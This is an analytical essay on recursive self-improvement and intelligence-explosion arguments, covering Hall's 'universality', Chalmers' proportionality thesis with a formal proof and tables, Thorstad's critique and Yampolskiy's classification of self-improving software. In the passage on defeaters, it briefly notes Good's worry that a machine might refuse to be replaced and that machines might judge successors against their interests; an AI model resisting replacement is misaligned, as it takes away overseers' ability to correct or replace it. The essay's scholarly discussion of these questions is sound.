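Sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a learning machine could go on improving itself without limit. Hall explains that the label came from decades of experience with programs that seemed to learn well and then "ran out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. He accepts that this happened to many particular programs, but asks whether it must happen to all possible ones. He calls the level at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory.

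Several of the arguments against universality rest on known examples. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Humans don't improve themselves exponentially. AI programs that learned from experience couldn't get beyond a predefined area, and the general ones depended on programmers for what they "learned". A more theoretical argument is that a system that learns quickly from few examples must favour some explanations over others, and the stronger this bias is, the more the system will miss.

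Hall replies that a similar argument would have shown that evolution should stop at single-celled life, because each added part makes the space of possible designs larger. Since evolution didn't stop, some feature of it must keep the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy that feature. He also notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than modern humans' brains, yet their technology stayed essentially constant for 100,000 years. Hall thinks a general ability to learn would explain why modern humans did so much better, though he infers this from the outcome and there could be other explanations.

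Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. A scientist has a limited memory, eventually dies, and may cling to a mistaken theory for a whole career. The community can replace its members and try many biases at once, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a group of them that works as scientists do. Universality would then require only enough machines with human-level intelligence. He concludes that universality is possible and that science is at least one example of it.

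A few centuries of scientific progress can't prove there is no limit, because progress towards a distant limit could look the same. The example also concerns learning about the world, whereas Hall defined universality as a program's ability to improve itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, science is weak self-improvement, done by brains whose design doesn't change. A community of machines might learn enough to redesign its members, but the history of science doesn't show that it would.

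Hall distinguished ability from speed. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, computers of the same cost would run it a thousand times as fast as a person thinks, so it could produce a human lifetime's work in a couple of weeks. But he suggested that a fast AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140, about what he thought a research scientist needs, might improve itself exponentially. Even then, he thought this self-improvement would take a community of such AIs, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined.

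He also expected early human-level AIs to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. This forecast looks wrong now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, but it was only one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff.

### A shorter definition

Later writers narrowed the term "seed AI". An older definition, kept in the revision history at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a seed AI as the starting point for a recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence. The newer definition, which also appears on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes it as a general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its source code without human intervention. According to the entry, it can still start with minimal intelligence.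 Editors have since marked LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry as needing an update because it still describes the Singularity Institute as trying to build one.

Read strictly, the newer wording would exclude most of the development Yudkowsky described, in which programmers do most of the work until the AI can take over. It also limits self-modification to changes in source code. That suits a program like the file sorter better than a neural network, which stores what it has learned in numerical parameters. Yudkowsky's account of self-understanding covered stored data as well as code.

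The term "recursive self-improvement" has become broader. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the term, but applies it even when humans still do almost all the work, or when an AI builds an entirely new system instead of changing itself. By this definition, a laboratory whose engineers use each model to help build the next would be practising recursive self-improvement, although it would not have a seed AI as LessWrong defines it.

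## What does Chalmers' proportionality argument prove, and what does it assume?

Good assumed that each machine could design one better than itself, and Yudkowsky had no estimate of how capable a seed AI must be before its improvements sustain themselves. Chalmers stated a condition, the proportionality thesis, under which the chain of designs continues. If the thesis is true, the rest of his argument follows by mathematical induction, unless something stops the machines from using their abilities. He offered much less support for the thesis itself.

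### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He judges all three by their behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

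The argument has three premises: there will be AI (the equivalence premise), AI will lead to AI+ (the extension premise), and AI+ will lead to AI++ (the amplification premise). Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two.

Chalmers also adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if it covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. A machine that isn't clever enough to design a better one is therefore a counterexample to the amplification premise, not a defeater.

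Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live where it did evolve, however rarely that happens, so our existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

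The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and thinks a simulated brain would at least help people find an extendible method.

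In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy quotes an objection to this step from the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Walsh thinks the idea of a singularity "confuses intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve your intelligence", and he cites Chalmers' remark that people will soon be able to improve a learning algorithm that has produced AI. But in that remark people improve the algorithm, so the machine doesn't need that capability. Walsh's distinction matters more for the amplification premise, which requires the machines to do the designing.

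### The amplification premise

In Chalmers' numbered series of systems, AI<sub>1</sub> is the first AI+ and AI<sub>0</sub> is its creator. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, the smallest step that counts as a new generation. If AI<sub>0</sub> scores 100 on some scale and AI<sub>1</sub> scores 110, δ is 10.

To continue the series, Chalmers assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. AI<sub>0</sub> created AI<sub>1</sub>, which scores 110, so AI<sub>1</sub> can create a system that scores at least 120, AI<sub>2</sub> one that scores at least 130, and so on. Good's argument stopped at the second machine because he compared machines only with people, whereas Chalmers compares each machine with its creator.

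The proportionality thesis is the general form of this assumption. Chalmers states it as the claim that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He doubts that this holds for every possible system and all the way to infinity, so he offers weaker versions. The thesis need only hold for one class of systems, such as those with a particular architecture, provided that people can build an AI+ in that class and each member can build the next. It also need only hold for one value of δ and a limited number of generations, such as 100.

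A critic might still reply that no number of steps of size δ adds up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers answers this by making δ a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for example 100 times. Going from a score of 100 to 10,000 takes 990 generations if each system scores 10 points more than the last, but only 49 if each scores 10% more.

### The argument without intelligence

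Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that a scale devised for humans would make sense for machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument so that it applies to any ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming.

In this version, a parameter is a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter measures an ability if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that ability. Let G be a parameter that measures programming ability. Then G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x can create. If people score 100 on G, and the best programming system they can create would score 110, then G′ is 110 for people.

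Chalmers also needs a way to express "proportionate". A parameter G strictly tracks a parameter H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

H(a) / H(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If one system has twice the G of another, it must have at least twice the H.

G is self-amplifying, relative to a starting system, if that system can create another with a higher G than its own and G strictly tracks G′ in all downstream systems. Downstream systems are those that descend from the starting system through a line of creators with ever higher G.

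1. Let AI<sub>0</sub> be humanity. By the first condition, people can create a system AI<sub>1</sub> with a higher G than their own. Let δ be the ratio G(AI<sub>1</sub>) / G(AI<sub>0</sub>), which is greater than 1.
2. By strict tracking, G′ must rise by at least the same ratio, so G′(AI<sub>1</sub>) ≥ δ × G′(AI<sub>0</sub>). This counts AI<sub>0</sub> as the first member of its own line.
3. People created AI<sub>1</sub>, so the best system they can create is at least as good as AI<sub>1</sub>. In symbols, G′(AI<sub>0</sub>) ≥ G(AI<sub>1</sub>). Together with step 2, this gives G′(AI<sub>1</sub>) ≥ δ × G(AI<sub>1</sub>).
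4. AI<sub>1</sub> can therefore create a system AI<sub>2</sub> with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI<sub>2</sub> and to every later system, so after n generations G is at least δ<sup>n</sup> times the human level.

With the invented scores, δ is 1.1. AI<sub>1</sub> scores 110 and can create a system that scores 121, which can create one that scores 133.1.

The proof is valid, but anyone who accepts the strict-tracking condition has already accepted nearly the whole conclusion. The condition is equivalent to saying that the ratio of G′ to G never falls as G rises. People start with a ratio of 1.1, so every later system can also create something at least 10% better than itself. The proof is useful because a critic can see from it exactly which assumption to deny.

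Runaway growth in programming ability would matter mainly for the other abilities that grew with it, such as scientific reasoning. To show that these would grow too, Chalmers needs only a much weaker relation, loose tracking. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, every system with enough G exceeds that level. This condition would hold even if reasoning ability rose by only one point each time programming ability grew tenfold. If superhuman reasoning required a 1,000-fold increase in programming ability, 73 generations that each improved it by 10% would be enough.

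### Constant gains and shrinking gains

Chalmers accepts that the thesis would fail if returns diminished, and gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with a constant gain of 10%, starting from a human score of 100.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain that halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
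| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With a constant gain, the score passes 100 times the human level in generation 49, but it never gets more than about 21% above the human level if the gain halves each generation.

In both columns a better system is also a better designer. In the right-hand column, people can create a system that scores 110, and AI<sub>1</sub> can create one that scores 115.5. G has risen by 10% but G′ by only 5%, and the ratio between them has fallen from 1.1 to 1.05. So Good's argument that more intelligent machines will be better at designing machines is not enough, because they have to be better by a large enough factor.

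The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions rule out such a series, because each system must exceed the last by at least δ. This answers McDermott's formal point, but the same difficulty then applies to another premise, that there will always be a system able to create a successor this much better, which Chalmers agreed was open to question.

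Halving is an extreme case. If the gains shrink slowly enough, the thesis can fail without preventing superintelligence. If each gain is 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% and so on), G passes Chalmers' example threshold of 100 times the human level in generation 144 and levels off at about 130 times. If each gain is instead 3% smaller, G levels off at about 26 times the human level and never reaches the threshold.

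### The same machines on another scale

Suppose G grows by 10% a generation, and a second observer records the base-10 logarithm of G instead. Both scales rank all systems in the same order, so by Chalmers' basic definition they measure the same ability. On the new scale, people score 2, AI<sub>1</sub> 2.041 and AI<sub>2</sub> 2.083. Each system can create one that scores 0.041 more. This is a gain of 2.1% for people, but only 1.0% by generation 49, when the score is about 4.03.

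The logarithm of G therefore doesn't strictly track its own successor measure, the highest logarithm of G that a system can produce in its creations. G is self-amplifying but its logarithm isn't, even though both measure the same machines. Reaching 100 times the human score would take 4,784 generations on the new scale, instead of 49.

Chalmers acknowledged this problem, writing that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. When he restated the thesis in 2012, he required only that an increase of δ in intelligence yield an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems designed. The logarithmic scale meets that condition exactly, because a constant ratio between successive machines on the original scale is a constant difference on the logarithmic one.

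Rescaling can also make the argument succeed. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, discussed a measure that scores agents from 0 to 1 by averaging their performance over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Three successive machines that scored 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would be approaching a ceiling. But if we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the same machines score 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter used this transformation for an imaginary world in which intelligence means playing chess well. He thought the original scale was more plausible there, and that a rise to infinity on the new scale was probably not a real intelligence explosion.

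Some measures rule out even the first step. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) rates a system by the computable ordinals it knows, a kind of number that extends counting beyond the finite. The paper assumes that a designer knows its machine's code and knows that the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer can then roughly take everything the machine knows about these numbers and go further, so on this measure the machine must be less intelligent than its designer, and G′ is always below G. The paper also suggests avoiding this result by having two systems design a third together, each keeping its part of the code secret from the other.

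The logician Selmer Bringsjord graded intelligence by the class of problems a system can compute and reached a similar conclusion. An ordinary computer can't create a machine of a higher class, so on his view AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a mouse and Einstein might belong to the same class, and that a measure on which they rank the same has little to do with what people usually mean by intelligence.

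That reply is reasonable, but an appeal to intuition doesn't settle whether a machine is 10% or 20% more intelligent than its maker. Chalmers suggests in passing that a parameter's degrees should correspond to degrees of the ability "in some formal or intuitive sense", but his argument requires this, because strict tracking compares ratios.

In chess, a ratio of playing strengths is meaningful, but a ratio of Elo ratings is not. Forethought points out that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of winning, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent. Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating, however, would change the ratios between ratings without changing any prediction.

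To support the argument, a scale would need ratios of this kind, and we would have to choose it before knowing whether the machines' scores explode on it. We would also need an independent reason to call some multiple of the human score superintelligence. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) defines the singularity as exponential growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale", but the choice of scale can determine whether growth is exponential at all.

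One candidate scale is the number of human researchers needed to match a system's work. A system scoring 200 would do twice as much research as one scoring 100, although a thousand average researchers may never do what one exceptional researcher can. The value of G′ on any such scale would be an empirical question.

### What could stop the series

Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three groups. An obstacle is structural if no interesting ability amplifies itself, correlational if an ability amplifies itself but little else improves with it, and a manifestation obstacle if the systems could continue improving but don't.

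One structural obstacle would be an upper limit on intelligence not far above the human level. Hutter notes that in a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, nobody could be more intelligent than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast computers became. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit in a world as rich as ours. Hutter also doubts that humans are near the limit, but says he can't rule it out.

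People might also be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, in which case G′ would not exceed G at the start. Chalmers answers this with his arguments for the first two premises. Another possibility is that every small change to a design makes it worse, even though much better designs exist. He answers that designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are probably many routes to a better one. A designer can also identify a promising design that is quite different from the current one and go directly to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

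Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities to produce breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. As evidence, he argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer when an average human would have designed nothing important.

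Chalmers also recounts a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who asked whether Good's argument would work equally well for teaching. A "superteacher" who surpassed all others at every kind of teaching would also be better at training teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that people could train the first superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, since the capacity of the human brain limits what they can learn. He thinks the difference may be that a designer of AI is not stuck with the same brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form can't be what makes the original convincing.

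Chalmers admits that programming ability might grow without bringing wisdom or happiness. G could correlate with happiness even if it didn't directly make systems happy, as long as better designers were also better at creating happy systems and chose to do so. He calls the strength of such correlations an open question.

Among the manifestation obstacles, Chalmers mentions disasters and shortages of resources, and notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something such as energy. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Hutter, however, finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a society of machines with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the machines keep improving their algorithms.

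Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. He raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the United States wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. The machines might also see that creating their successors wasn't in their interests. Good also worried that a machine might refuse to be replaced.

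### Thorstad's critique

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, focuses on the structural obstacle that Chalmers found most serious. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect machine intelligence to keep growing fast over many generations.

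Thorstad's main complaint about the Turing example is that it shows returns at only one point. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Returns that were high then could be low 40 generations into self-improvement. Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers shifts between intelligence and the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they couldn't have designed a computer. The example also fails if we consider only design ability, because Turing's computers couldn't design anything, and his success suggests that his ability was far above average rather than slightly above it.

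These objections to the example succeed. Chalmers' restricted version of the thesis needs to hold for only 49 generations of 10% gains, but one observation about the first generation is no evidence about the other 48.

The first of several reasons Thorstad gives to expect falling returns is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will remain even if machines do the research.

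He also expects bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Building factories and generating electricity take time too, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

He also argues that performance has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains.

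The evidence from games depends on the scale, because the survey measured chess and Go by Elo rating. On the usual Elo formula, a gain of 120 points doubles a player's strength, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in strength. If each doubling of computing power adds more than 120 points, strength grows faster than computing power, and if it adds fewer, strength grows more slowly. Thorstad's argument requires strength to grow more slowly, and a straight line on a graph of Elo ratings doesn't establish that. The same objection doesn't automatically apply to weather forecasts or protein folding, which are measured in other units.

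In reply to the argument from harder ideas, a commenter on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles how much research the machines do in a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each doubling took three times as much research, the second would take 18 months and the third 27. The commenter directed this criticism at one of Thorstad's blog posts and thought the paper avoided the mistake.

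This reply replaces intelligence with the amount of research that machines can do, which Chalmers' formal version allows. It answers the claim that harder ideas must slow progress, but it doesn't show that research output will grow faster than the difficulty. The commenter added that economic growth has accelerated in much the same way over the long run, so a continuation of the pattern isn't extraordinary. This affects how strong the evidence must be, because Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

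Another reader in the same discussion asked why growth must be "sustained", when a few days of it might be enough. The answer was that accelerating growth which soon stops, like the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, has an impressive result but doesn't cause a discontinuity in history. The reader replied that the discontinuity comes as soon as humans are no longer the most intelligent agents. In Chalmers' terms, that happens at AI+, before the argument uses the amplification premise. They disagreed partly about how much intelligence it takes to change history, which the proportionality thesis doesn't address.

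*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between them. According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change the abilities of AI models enough to matter for safety within a short time. That would take far fewer than 49 generations of 10% improvement, since seven would nearly double a system's score.

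The 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "implausible", but Thorstad softened this to "undersupported" in the published version. "Undersupported" fits his case against Chalmers better because, although falling returns in drug research make the proportionality thesis doubtful, nobody has measured how the ability to design AI systems changes from one generation of designers to the next.

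A journal published 26 responses to Chalmers' article, and in his 2012 reply he called it "a mild disappointment" that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis. By his count, seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, but only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. He suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on the thesis, and said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. But he thought speed and numbers might produce something close to it, even if machines couldn't become much more intelligent than people. He gave the example of a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which would be far beyond us.

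### Generations and years

The induction is over generations of systems and does not specify how long each one takes. G′ is the best system that a designer can create in any amount of time. To conclude that AI++ will follow "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. He treats a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones, as logically independent of the intelligence explosion.

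Forty-nine generations would fit into 30 years only if they averaged a little over seven months each. Forethought calls this interval the generation time and notes that for many ways of improving AI it could be months or years, since somebody has to train a new model or manufacture new chips. The proportionality thesis allows the generation time to grow. Suppose the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes 10% longer than the last because the work is harder. If every system is still 10% better than its creator, the thesis holds throughout, but the 49th generation arrives after more than a thousand years.

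## How does Yampolskiy separate three kinds of self-improving software?

Chalmers compares designers by the best system they can create, and does not specify what changes inside the software from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy starts with those changes. In 2015 he sorted software into three levels: modification, improvement and recursive improvement. He also calls the last two weak and strong self-improvement.

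### Three levels

Yampolskiy's lowest level is self-modification without improvement. It includes viruses that disguise themselves with polymorphic or metamorphic code, and programs that rewrite their own code to make it harder to reverse-engineer.

Weak self-improvement makes software better at its task, often by adjusting it to its surroundings or its users. Yampolskiy's main example is the genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate solutions by a fixed formula and combines the best ones to produce the next batch. The file sorter could work this way if it kept 50 combinations of settings, timed each one every night and mixed the fastest. It would sort faster, but its method of mixing would stay the same. Yampolskiy expects such a program to find the easy improvements first, then fewer and smaller ones. He doubts it will become a fundamentally more capable algorithm.

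He also puts metalearning, or "learning to learn", at this level, despite its name. A program might try five learning methods on each new task and keep whichever works best. It will learn many tasks faster, but the part that chooses never changes. Yudkowsky calls this non-recursive optimization, because one component optimizes a different one. Yampolskiy also places a compiler that optimizes its own code at this level, because the gains soon run out.

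Strong self-improvement is the only kind that could replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so more than once. Each new version should also be better than the original at optimizing later versions. The file sorter might replace its genetic algorithm with a routine that predicts good settings from the computer's specifications, and later replace that routine with one that reasons about its own code.

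Yampolskiy's levels don't rank software by how much it modifies itself, although he describes them as degrees of self-modification. A metamorphic virus may rewrite every line of its code, but it ranks one level below a genetic algorithm that adjusts a single number, because only the algorithm's change is an improvement.

The lowest level excludes improvement by definition, so the levels are separate classes. A program doesn't get closer to self-improvement by disguising its code more thoroughly. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a conference paper based on the same material, Yampolskiy acknowledges that recursive improvement is a subset of improvement, which is a subset of modification, but he still treats them "as separate classes". This leaves no obvious place for a program that edits itself and gets worse. It hasn't improved, but it also doesn't match his examples of the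 lowest level, which all leave the program working as before.

### Five conditions for the top level

Yampolskiy attaches five conditions to recursive self-improvement:

- The system gets better at getting better.
- Its returns don't diminish. It continues to make significant improvements, and they become more substantial with time.
- Its improvement is open-ended.
- It can replace its original algorithm completely, several times.
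- It engineers new resources instead of buying more of the kind it already has.

Yampolskiy writes that recursive self-improvement "requires" the system to get better at improving itself, but that it is only "theorized" to escape diminishing returns. He presents open-endedness as a consequence of escaping them.

A system can get better at improving itself while its returns diminish. Suppose the file sorter starts at 10,000 files a minute and the disk limits it to 20,000. On the first night, its search routine closes 10% of the gap. The sorter also rewrites the routine every night, so it closes 20% of the remaining gap on the second night, 30% on the third, and so on.

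| Night | Share of remaining gap closed | Gain (files a minute) | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 1,800 | 12,800 |
| 3 | 30% | 2,160 | 14,960 |
| 4 | 40% | 2,016 | 16,976 |
| 5 | 50% | 1,512 | 18,488 |
| 6 | 60% | 907 | 19,395 |

If we gave two of these routines the same program to improve, the later one would always do better. The gains still shrink from the fourth night on because there is less left to gain. The sorter also fails the open-endedness condition because it can never pass 20,000.

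Gains can also grow without a better improver. A routine that never changes but adds 10% every night would add 1,000 files a minute on the first night, 1,100 on the second and 1,210 on the third. The gains grow in absolute terms but stay at 10%. Yampolskiy notes that one would have to decide which to measure, but he doesn't decide.

Improvement can also be open-ended while returns diminish. Suppose the speed increases by 1,000 files a minute on the first night, half of that on the second, a third of that on the third, and so on. If no disk limited it, the speed would eventually pass any given figure, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 files a minute would take 12,367 nights, about 34 years.

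Replacing an algorithm is also different from getting better at searching. A fixed search routine could switch the sorter to three different sorting methods in turn without getting any better at searching. A genetic algorithm that adjusted its own mutation rate might get better at searching and still be the same genetic algorithm.

The condition about resources comes closest to following from the others. Yampolskiy argues that a system with more memory runs better but isn't better at improving itself. That is true if we hold its resources fixed when we measure its capacity to improve. Otherwise, a second processor would let the file sorter test 400 settings a night instead of 200 and find better ones. His own example of an acceptable change, engineering a faster type of memory, is also doubtful, because he goes on to write that hardware improvements probably just speed a system up, while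 getting better at improving takes new algorithms.

Under this condition, an AI that followed a strategy Hall once suggested would not count as recursively self-improving, even if it grew more capable for decades. Yampolskiy reports Hall's view that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because it couldn't compete with companies like Intel.

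Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, gives a mathematical example of recursion that stops. Wang represents a program by its probabilities of producing each program in a finite set. The system keeps a new program only if it is better at leading to good future programs. In an example with four programs, program 1 is the best. Program 3 produces each of the four with a probability of 25%, while program 2 produces program 1 with a probability of 75%. Reaching program 1 takes 8/3 steps on average from program 3, but only 4/3 from program 2, so a system that moves from program 3 to program 2 becomes twice as fast at finding the best program. The system stops changing once it finds program 1, because no other program is better.

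Wang also simulated a set of about a million programs, and all 100 runs reached the best one. The average number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. But Wang had to rank the programs in advance, which took longer than checking every program to find the best. The model therefore shows that a system can improve its ability to improve itself and then stop improving, but it isn't a practical way to build such a system.

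Yampolskiy's top level thus combines recursion with something close to an explosion. It falls short of one because none of the five conditions requires the improvements to come quickly. If a system improves by 10%, then 20%, then 40%, its improvements become more substantial, but if they take one, four and sixteen years, its average yearly improvement falls.

People still disagree about whether the term should include this extra requirement. METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, reports in a post on the economics of recursive self-improvement that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to improving models, while others reserve it for feedback that is strong enough. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which creates an even better one, and so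 on. His description requires continued improvement but not growing improvements. The file sorter in the table would meet it for the first six nights, if each night's version counts as a new system, but would not meet Yampolskiy's.

### Better at chess, worse at poker

All three levels depend on what counts as an improvement. For general-purpose software, Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems if one is better at chess and the other at poker. He calls this obstacle the "multidimensionality of optimization".

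Suppose a program scores 60 at chess and 50 at poker, and its successor scores 70 and 45. If both games count equally, the average rises from 55 to 57.5. If poker counts three times as much as chess, the average falls from 52.5 to 51.25. A program that made this change to itself would have improved itself only if chess makes up more than a third of the total weight.

Yampolskiy goes further and claims that no change is strictly an improvement, because every gain comes with a loss somewhere else. A theorem supports this in an extreme setting. A policy, which is a complete rule for choosing actions, is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across the set of all environments a computer could generate. Any change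 that helps in one of these environments therefore hurts in another.

Some of these environments are very strange. In another proof, Leike and Hutter construct one that behaves normally until an agent departs from a particular policy, and then never rewards it again. An agent that had been following that policy successfully would lose by changing, however sensible the change. But nobody needs software that does well in such an environment. On a realistic list of tasks, a change can help with some and harm none. If the file sorter stops calculating the same number twice, it finishes sooner and still puts every file in the same folder. Yampolskiy himself counts solving the same problems faster as an improvement, so his claim is too strong.

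When a change does involve a trade-off, somebody has to choose the weights. Yampolskiy suggests approximating intelligence with IQ tests adapted to machines, but the choice of tests then determines the weights. Giving more weight to simpler environments also requires a choice, because an environment's simplicity depends on the reference computer used to describe it. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealized agent with the highest possible intelligence on the scale Hutter discussed. They showed that changing the reference computer can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and can bring the score of any policy that a computer can follow arbitrarily close to the maximum.

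Yampolskiy adds that a system would have to test intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem. Such testing is easier for tasks with rules that decide the result. A weak chess program can find out which of two stronger programs is better by making them play each other and counting the wins. A system would have more trouble comparing two scientific theories that it couldn't understand.

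### Other ways to classify recursive systems

Yampolskiy also sorts recursive systems by how many improvements they can make. The simplest makes a single fundamental improvement, so it would fail his condition that the software replace its algorithm several times. He also allows that an upper bound might limit every recursive system to a finite number of worthwhile rewrites, so none would be open-ended. He seems to treat his conditions as a description of the fullest form of the process, not as requirements for every recursive system.

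Yampolskiy conjectures that if intelligence has an upper limit, all recursively self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence will converge on the same design, a practical version of AIXI. Leike and Hutter's results make this less likely. AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of reference computer, so two systems that approximate AIXI could behave very differently.

Systems also differ in how they discover improvements. A blind search checks every possible piece of source code up to some length and picks one that it can prove is better. If a provably better program exists within that length, the search will find it, but usually not in a useful amount of time. A string of 100 bits can hold only 12 characters of text, but there are about 10<sup>30</sup> such strings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

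Rice's theorem also limits blind search, because it implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property such as intelligence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by judging programs only on what they do within a fixed period. The file sorter could run each candidate for ten minutes on the same 1,000 files and count how many it sorts correctly. This test always finishes, but it doesn't show what the program would do if it ran for longer.

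The alternative to blind search is engineering, in which the system knows enough science to design and test its own replacement. Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent one more capable than itself.

Yampolskiy distinguishes direct from indirect recursive self-improvement by who makes the changes. In the direct kind, the system makes all of them. In the indirect kind, humans and software, or several artificial systems, work together. He is inconsistent about humans working with software. He writes that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" when scientists use better and better tools to build AI, because the scientists themselves remain unenhanced, but in the next sentence he classifies this as indirect recursive self-improvement. A laboratory where people choose the research problems and a model writes most of the code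 would therefore count either as indirect recursive self-improvement or not as self-improvement at all.

A self-improving system may be able to edit all of its code, or it may have to leave some parts alone, such as its goals or the module that checks new versions. Yampolskiy compares these fixed parts to stretches of DNA that stay the same across related species. They could help keep later versions working towards the original goal, but the more the system leaves fixed, the less of it can improve. If the checking module never changes, for example, the system can't correct a mistake in how it judges improvements, but if the module does change, something else has to judge the new one. Yampolskiy credits Hugo de Garis with observing that no higher module judges the structures at the top.

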